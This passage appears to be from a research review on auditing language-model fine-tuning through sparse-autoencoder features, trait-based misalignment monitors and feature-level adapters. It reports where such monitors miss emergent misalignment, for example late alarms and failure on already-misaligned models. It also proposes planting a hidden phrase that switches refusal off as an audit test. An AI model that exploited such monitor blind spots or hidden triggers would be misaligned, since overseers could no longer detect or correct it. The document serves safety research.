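Some of the training data also contained an unplanned error. About 11% of its examples used a message from the user as the model's target response, so the models learned to end their answers with an invented reply from the user. The team found the error when a language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour, not through a list of features. On prompts chosen to test for this behaviour, fixing the data lowered its rate in the worst model from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%.

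### An alarm instead of a list

If a developer already knows which failure to look for, a few well-chosen directions may work better than a dictionary. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction was the difference between the original model's average activations when instructed to display the trait and when instructed to do the opposite. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved along the seven directions on 115 neutral prompts.

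For each of four models, the team used four training datasets to train a separate predictor that estimates the rate of misaligned answers from those seven numbers. They tested the predictors on three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

| Information given to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
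|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change (PCA) | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the change in activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The SAE did worse than measuring how far the activation had moved. This counts against using SAE features as a general-purpose monitor, but this SAE was weak. The team trained it from scratch, apparently with only 256 features, and each predictor had just 156 checkpoints to learn from. With more inputs than examples, a predictor can easily fit patterns that don't carry over to new data.

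The paper describes the baseline as encoding the average shift in activation. If the SAE received only the shift, instead of the activations before and after, it could also have missed changes that its features describe perfectly. In the toy dictionary, raising "dangerous request" by 2 shifts the activation by (1.2, 1.6). Encoding that shift gives strengths of 0.2, 0.6 and 0, where the 0 is for "dangerous request", the only feature that changed. Applying a large published dictionary to the activations before and after would be a fairer comparison.

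A further test supports the trait directions by showing that the monitors respond to more than the amount of change in a model. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either reckless advice about extreme sports or harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the model 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Yet across all four models, the monitors flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

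The monitors don't explain that change. Nghiem and colleagues caution against reading the seven traits as separate measurements, and a predictor using honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints in the main test. In 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the behaviour four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. The predictors also depend on earlier examples of similar danger. Without the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets, they missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints, and they failed on models already misaligned when training began. A developer could use such a monitor to decide when to run a full evaluation, but would still need another way to find out what the model had learned.

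### What a bottleneck adds

An adapter that acts through features gives an auditor an exact record of what it added at one layer, and the auditor can delete items from that record. Reading the features of a model fine-tuned without a bottleneck gives only a list of effects. Some are side effects of changes in earlier layers, and none corresponds to a part of the weight change that the auditor could remove. The auditor can counteract a change in a feature while the model runs, as Du and colleagues did when they ablated the arithmetic features, but this adds a new edit and leaves the weight change in place.

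It is also harder to limit what the reading could miss. If training changes only an adapter at one layer, the rest of the model stays the same. After unrestricted training, the important change could be in a layer that nobody read, in the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture, or on prompts that nobody tried.

The main advantage of unrestricted training is that the developer can choose whatever method works best. Sinha and colleagues trained three models with SimPO on UltraFeedback, the same loss and preference data that led the FSRL models to write garbled text. The three models' MT-Bench scores went from 6.33 to 6.62, from 7.35 to 7.33 and from 4.84 to 4.59. But a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses in their activations about as well before training as after, so the models may have learned very little. Removing the bottleneck also doesn't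 guarantee a good model. Another method, ORPO, lowered the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 2.12, and full fine-tuning also harmed the smaller Gemma model's mathematics.

Reading the change after fine-tuning also lets an auditor switch dictionaries. If a better one appears later, the auditor can apply it to the same two models and may find something the old one missed. A crosscoder or a pooled dictionary can even include features that the original model lacked. An adapter's record, however, is tied to the dictionary used for training, including its wrong labels and missing concepts.

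But even when a model is trained through features, an auditor can still read it afterwards. If that reading disagrees with the adapter's record, as it can in the toy case, the auditor learns that the record is misleading about the edit. Using a bottleneck this way seems better than relying on its record alone, and it would add little work to an audit.

None of these studies trained the same model on the same data by both routes and gave auditors the two lists. Ferrao and colleagues came closest by training Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data both through features and without restriction. But they compared the resulting models by loss and test scores, which don't show whether an auditor would have learned more from the adapter's record than from a before-and-after reading of the unrestricted model. Until someone runs that comparison, unrestricted training followed by a careful reading looks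 like the safer choice for a model that people will use, because preference training through features damaged the models in its largest test.

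## How to measure whether a feature-level edit can be audited

Comparing an adapter's record with a reading taken afterwards requires measuring how useful each is to an auditor. Most experiments so far have instead measured whether the model behaved better. For each design, the table lists that result, what the design restricted, what it left free, and which of the predicted failures appeared.

| Case | Where the constraint sits | What stays free | Did behaviour improve? | Cost | Predicted failure that appeared |
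|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, clamped feature in Phi-3 Mini | One feature after layer 6, held at 12 | The rest of the activation | Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 58% to 96% | Refusal of harmless prompts rose from 6% to 68%; school mathematics fell from 83% to 36% | Side effects that a label such as "refusal" doesn't suggest |
| Ferrao and colleagues, FSRL on Gemma 2 2B | A short list of feature changes at layer 12 | When the adapter acts, and how strongly | Preference loss fell from 6.99 to 2.58 | School mathematics fell from 53% to 7%; garbled text | Labels gave little warning of the effects |
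| Wang and colleagues, SAILS on Gemma-2-9B | The starting value of B in five layers | A, and B once training begins | Safe responses rose from 58% to 99.6% | Little on multiple-choice tests, but the scores were close to guessing | B turned about 54° away from its feature directions |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, BLOCK-EM on Llama 3.1 8B | A penalty on 20 features at layer 20 | All other features and layers | Misalignment after one epoch was 2.8% instead of 40% | 12% of answers were incoherent | Misalignment returned with longer training |
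| Lei and colleagues, projection in Gemma 3 4B | The finished weight change in 14 layers | Only the scale of the change | Number theory rose from 29.6% to 33.9% | More than half the gain of the unprojected change | Most of the change lay outside the chosen directions, though the formula could explain this |
| Du and colleagues, and Chopra, features read afterwards | Nowhere | Everything | In Du's model, rewarded answers rose from 5.0% to 17.5% | No cost from a bottleneck | In Chopra's refusal-trained model, only 2 of 40 listed features had safety labels |

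Better behaviour is weak evidence that an edit can be audited, even for the designs that achieved it. Wang and colleagues also tried a safety instruction in the prompt, without any training, and on Gemma-2-9B it produced 94.2% safe responses, more than LoRA or full fine-tuning. No experiment in the table tested whether anyone could predict what the edit would do from the list of features alone.

### One strength for every feature

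Suppose an adapter raises refusal of harmful prompts from 60% to 95%. Its record lists features and strengths, and the exact strengths may carry information that the labels don't describe. To test this, an auditor can keep the adapter's choice of features on every token, keep the direction of each change, and replace all the strengths with one standard value s:

vᵢ → s × sign(vᵢ).

Suppose refusal is 78% with the fixed strengths, a gain of 18 points. The adapter gained 35 points with its learned strengths, so 51% of the gain remains and the rest depended on the learned strengths.

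None of the experiments in the table included this proposed test. The closest was Ferrao and colleagues' comparison of their adapter with a fixed vector, which they built from the average difference in feature strengths between preferred and rejected responses and added at every token. The fixed vector removed both the adapter's selection of features and its strengths, so we can't tell from the much higher loss which of the two mattered. Doubling the best vector raised the loss from 5.39 to 6.14, so the size of an edit does matter.

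The choice of s could decide the result. If an edit changes two perpendicular features by 0.9 and 0.1, setting both changes to their average (s = 0.5) shortens the total shift from 0.91 to 0.71. Refusal might then fall simply because the edit is weaker. Using s = 0.64 would keep the length the same.

Matching lengths may still not be enough. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined edits that make Llama 3.1 8B switch between "is" and "are". The researchers recomputed the feature strengths by a second method, which used only features that were already active and reproduced the activations at least as well. The original edit switched the model's answer on 175 of 304 test inputs. When they scaled each recomputed edit to the same length as the original, 11 of those switches disappeared and a new one appeared.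 When they instead scaled each recomputed edit until it moved the model's output probabilities as far as the original had, every decision matched the original's.

The best rule for matching strength varied from case to case. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the length separately at each token came closest to the original edit.

Matching the change in output has a drawback for a refusal test. If the edit mostly changes refusal, scaling the fixed-strength version until it changes the output by the same amount will restore much of the refusal by construction. Zhang and colleagues treat such matching as a diagnostic because it uses the output for the same input being tested. It seems better to choose s by length, on separate prompts, and report the output-matched figure as a check. If the two figures are far apart, the 51% doesn't mean much.

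The test also needs many prompts. With 200 harmful prompts in each condition, and treating the conditions as independent, the 95% interval around 51% runs from about 32% to 71%. With 2,000 prompts per condition, it would narrow to about six points either way.

A large drop would not by itself prove leakage, because an adapter might raise "dangerous request" more for nerve agents than for fireworks, as the label implies it should. One test is to allow a few levels instead of one. If low, medium and high recover 33 of the 35 points, an auditor can ignore the exact values. Another test is to swap the strengths between two prompts that raters judge equally dangerous and on which the adapter changed the same features. The labels fit both prompts equally well, so if the swap turns a refusal into an answer, the strengths encoded information that the labels don't describe.

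Even if the whole gain survived, the choice of features would remain untested, and that choice can carry far more information than a single decision to refuse. Swapping the entire edit, including its features, between matched prompts would also test that choice.

### Standing in for true values

The leakage scores for concept bottleneck models would be more direct, but they need true values for each concept, which SAE features lack. A language model could supply a substitute by rating how well each passage fits the feature's label. Leakage would then be any information about refusal that is in the activation strengths but not in the ratings.

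A careless rater would inflate the measured leakage. Suppose the strengths carry 0.5 bits about refusal, and a perfect reader could get 0.4 bits from the label, but the rater gets only 0.2. The measured leakage is then 0.3 bits (0.5 − 0.2), while the real leakage is 0.1 bits (0.5 − 0.4).

Artificial data can avoid the problem. The robot pictures of Skirzyński and colleagues follow a known rule, so a researcher can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the data. For language models, a researcher could assemble requests from known parts, such as a topic, a format and a degree of danger, and train the adapter to refuse by a chosen rule. The known parts would then serve as true values for any feature whose label names one of them. A high leakage score on these requests would be a clear warning, but a low score wouldn't guarantee a low score on real requests.

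### An adapter built on random directions

Fixing the strengths does not test the dictionary itself. To test it, a control adapter would replace the decoder directions with random directions of the same length and otherwise train in the same way.

If the control did as well, the improvement would come from having a flexible adapter at that layer, not from the features. This could easily happen, since 65,536 random directions span all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B just as a dictionary does. The improved behaviour would then not be evidence that the features are the right units of change. The labels might still be informative, because auditors can use an SAE to interpret the control's shift afterwards, as they can with any other shift.

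Comparing the lengths of the lists as well as the gains makes the test more informative. Among 65,536 random directions in a space of that size, the one closest to any particular target has a cosine of only about 0.1 with it, so the control would have to combine many of them. If real features match the change that training requires, the real adapter should get the same gain from far fewer. Equal gains from lists of equal length would be evidence against that match.

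BLOCK-EM included a milder control, a penalty on 20 random features from the same dictionary, which didn't reduce misalignment. This control is milder because those features are still learned directions with labels. SAILS had neither kind of control. A convenient way to build the stricter one is to use the SAE from Korznikov and colleagues, whose decoder directions stay at their random starting values while its encoder learns. This SAE still describes each activation with a short list of strengths, so one can train an adapter on it without changing anything else.

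### The recovery curve

An incomplete dictionary calls for a different measure, the share of an unrestricted fine-tune's effect that an adapter recovers when it may use only k features:

R(k) = (effect with k features) / (effect of unrestricted fine-tuning),

where both effects are changes from the original model. Plotted against k, the curve of a dictionary that contains what training needs should rise quickly and level off near 1. If it levels off well below 1, something is missing from the dictionary or out of reach at that layer. A slow climb through hundreds of features with unrelated labels would suggest that the adapter is assembling a missing direction from pieces.

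Alshami and colleagues draw similar curves for image classifiers. They rank concepts by how much masking each one lowers the score of the correct class, then remove them from the model one at a time, or add them back to an empty bottleneck. On bird images, accuracy fell most steeply for models with yes-or-no concepts. Concept embedding models were the least sensitive, which suggests that they spread the evidence over many concepts. For a trained edit, retraining the adapter at each k would be better than trimming a finished one, because the parts of a finished edit may depend on one another.

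FSRL gives a few points on such a curve. The shares below come from the preference losses in Gemma 2 2B, where full fine-tuning lowered the loss by 4.80.

| What the edit could use | Features changed per token | Preference loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector made from features | the same on every token | 5.39 | 33% |
| Any features except style | 78 | 3.90 | 64% |
| Any features, final adapter | 95 | 2.58 | 92% |
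| Any features, earlier adapter | 360 | 2.60 | 91% |
| A fixed budget of 1.6% of features, earlier adapter | about 1,050 | 2.69 | 90% |

The rows don't form a single curve, because the last two used a different SAE and had no floor at zero. Still, about 95 well-chosen features recovered as much as 1,000 did, which looks encouraging for auditors because they would have fewer features to read.

Loss is a poor choice for the vertical axis, though. For the 9B model, Ferrao and colleagues report a loss of 2.46 for FSRL and 2.74 for a fully fine-tuned model published by SimPO's developers. By the formula, FSRL recovered 108% of the effect, yet its responses won only 0.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The curve should instead show behaviour, with separate lines for measures such as performance in mathematics, refusal of harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones.

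Another check is to ban the features that the adapter used and train again. Ferrao and colleagues did one round of this with style features, and the 64% in the table is the result. Further rounds would show how many different lists of features can produce the same behaviour. If the second list has labels close to the first, the dictionary has probably split one concept among several features, which an auditor can accept. If refusal returns through features for medicine and numbered lists, the labels on the first list didn't explain the refusal either.

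Training time and layer also matter. The misalignment that BLOCK-EM had blocked came back with further epochs, so a restriction that holds for one epoch should also be tested at two, four and eight. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalising features at the final layer worked much less well than at a middle one, so a low curve at one layer doesn't rule out a suitable feature at another.

All of these checks leave some doubt about whether a concept is missing from the dictionary. The surest test would be to remove one deliberately. A researcher could delete every feature with a medical label, train an adapter to refuse medical requests, and see which labels appear in its record. If incomplete dictionaries behave as predicted, the adapter will still learn to refuse, but its record will show the change under other labels. If it fails to learn, the restriction on the adapter is tighter than the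 geometry suggests.

### What label scores measure

Auditors reading any of these lists depend on the labels, and the usual way of scoring labels is lenient. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the right words in a passage were highlighted. For the largest model, the labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained original. The trained version had a clear lead only in small models.

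Features in a language model with random weights can't represent anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that these features tend to respond to one word or a few, perhaps because random layers preserve much of the structure of the text. Such a feature can still have a perfectly accurate label, such as "bomb" for a feature that is active only on that word. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the score didn't reflect the difference. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

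Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE instead of the model, and their restricted versions did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on several tests. For example, when single features had to pick out known concepts such as sentiment, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. In one restricted version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could still come from training, and the encoder was unrestricted. Because this version could still learn, the similar scores are better evidence that the tests are insensitive than that SAEs learn nothing.

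Their results on artificial data are harder to dismiss. Even when all 3,200 true features were equally common, one widely used type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of them, while another type, TopK, recovered nearly all. The true features of a real model are unknown, so nobody knows which of these outcomes they have.

Labels are also less reliable for rare features than their scores suggest. Wang and colleagues warn that machine-written labels can have high recall but poor precision, meaning they fit most passages where the feature is active but also many where it isn't. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of tokens, and its label fits 90% of those tokens and 5% of the others. The label would score well on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, but the feature is active on only 3.5% of all the tokens the label fits.

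Automatic scores can disagree about which features are clear. Alshami and colleagues measured in two ways whether an image feature has a single meaning. Two SAE-based models ranked among the least clear on the score that relied on a language model's descriptions, but were mostly clear on the score that grouped the images by visual similarity, in line with earlier studies that had asked people. Both scores used only the 15 images on which each feature was strongest. Researchers often label language-model features from their strongest examples too, but the most prominent edits in FSRL had strengths of 0.22 to 0.51, so a small edit may work in a range that the label was not written to describe.

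### Predicting what a removal will do

Label scores can't show that labels predict effects, so it makes sense to test prediction directly. A reader, who could be a person or a language model, sees one item from the record, which gives the feature's label and the direction and size of the change. The reader predicts how removing that change will affect a fixed set of behaviours. The researcher then removes it and measures those behaviours. A second group of readers gets the same items with the labels shuffled, which shows how much readers could guess from the sizes alone.

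Evidence of this kind is scarce. Vetter and colleagues came close to providing it when they chose features by label to induce misalignment, and their choices were right about one time in five. The agent in *AuditBench* investigated models freely and didn't have to predict the effect of a particular edit.

Most removals will probably do very little, so plain accuracy would reward a reader who always answers "no change". If 80 of 100 removals change nothing, this reader is right 80% of the time without looking at a label. Averaging the accuracy on removals that change something with the accuracy on removals that don't lowers this reader's score to 50%.

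Label errors also add up over a long list. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with a model that checks Sudoku boards by judging 27 rows, columns and blocks. If it wrongly faults each one 1% of the time, independently, it will reject 24% of valid boards. An FSRL adapter changes about 95 features per token. If each label has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that none of the 95 is badly wrong is below 1%. Many of the errors would be harmless, but the reader wouldn't know which.

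The test should also cover groups of items, because a group's effect may differ from the sum of its items' effects. Ferrao and colleagues ran a relevant ablation in which they removed the edits to alignment features, the edits to style features, and then both, but they didn't ask anyone to predict the results.

| Model | Rise in loss, alignment removed | Rise in loss, style removed | Sum of the two | Rise in loss, both removed |
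|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 2.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.64 |

In the 9B model, removing both categories did 71% more damage than the separate results would suggest. Some of the excess may arise because the loss is nonlinear, but its direction is what one would expect if the parts of a trained edit depend on one another. An auditor who had tested each category alone would have badly underestimated the damage from removing both.

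Readers should make predictions for prompts that resemble the training data and for shifted prompts, such as jailbreaks, other languages and long conversations. If edits to language models resemble leaky concept models, predictions will be much less accurate on the shifted prompts.

The researcher should also count side effects, meaning behaviours that changed by more than the usual variation between runs and that the reader didn't predict. Clamping a single feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered scores for exams, truthfulness and mathematics. A reader who saw only the label "refusal" would probably have predicted none of these falls, so the count would be at least three.

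If labels work, they should also save effort, because an auditor who can predict an edit's effect doesn't need to run the model. Skirzyński and colleagues measure something similar for concept models. They take the share of cases that a model handles at a required accuracy and subtract the share of concepts that a person had to check. Suppose an auditor of 100 edits tests 25 removals and can then commit to predictions on 60 of the edits at 90% accuracy. The saving is 60% − 25%, or 35%. If the saving were zero, the auditor could have done just as well by ignoring the labels and running the tests.

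### Results that would count against auditability

The prediction test should count most because it is closest to what an auditor does. If readers with the true labels predict no better than readers with shuffled ones, the edit isn't auditable through its labels, even if the list is sparse and the model behaves well. The removals may still be useful for experiments, but the auditor would then be learning from the experiments rather than the list.

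Success on familiar prompts but failure on shifted ones would be nearly as bad for a safety edit, since attackers deliberately choose unusual prompts. It would also be nearly as bad if the auditor deleted every item with a safety-related label and most of the new refusals remained. The random-direction control and the fixed-strength test are less decisive, because poor results on them wouldn't rule out that people can learn to read the record well enough. A tie with random directions undermines the claim that features made the training work, and a large loss at fixed strength shows that the auditor must take the numbers into account.

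Researchers should set the pass marks before they see the results. They should also avoid averaging the tests into one number, because a low leakage score can't make up for misleading labels. Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, purity and how well concepts match the right part of the image into a single risk score, but they call it a heuristic that doesn't replace the individual measures.

At least one test model should also contain a planted exception, such as a rare phrase that switches refusal off, because auditors could predict the model's behavior well on average and still miss it. The audit should fail unless they find the phrase, or at least the item in the record that responds to it.
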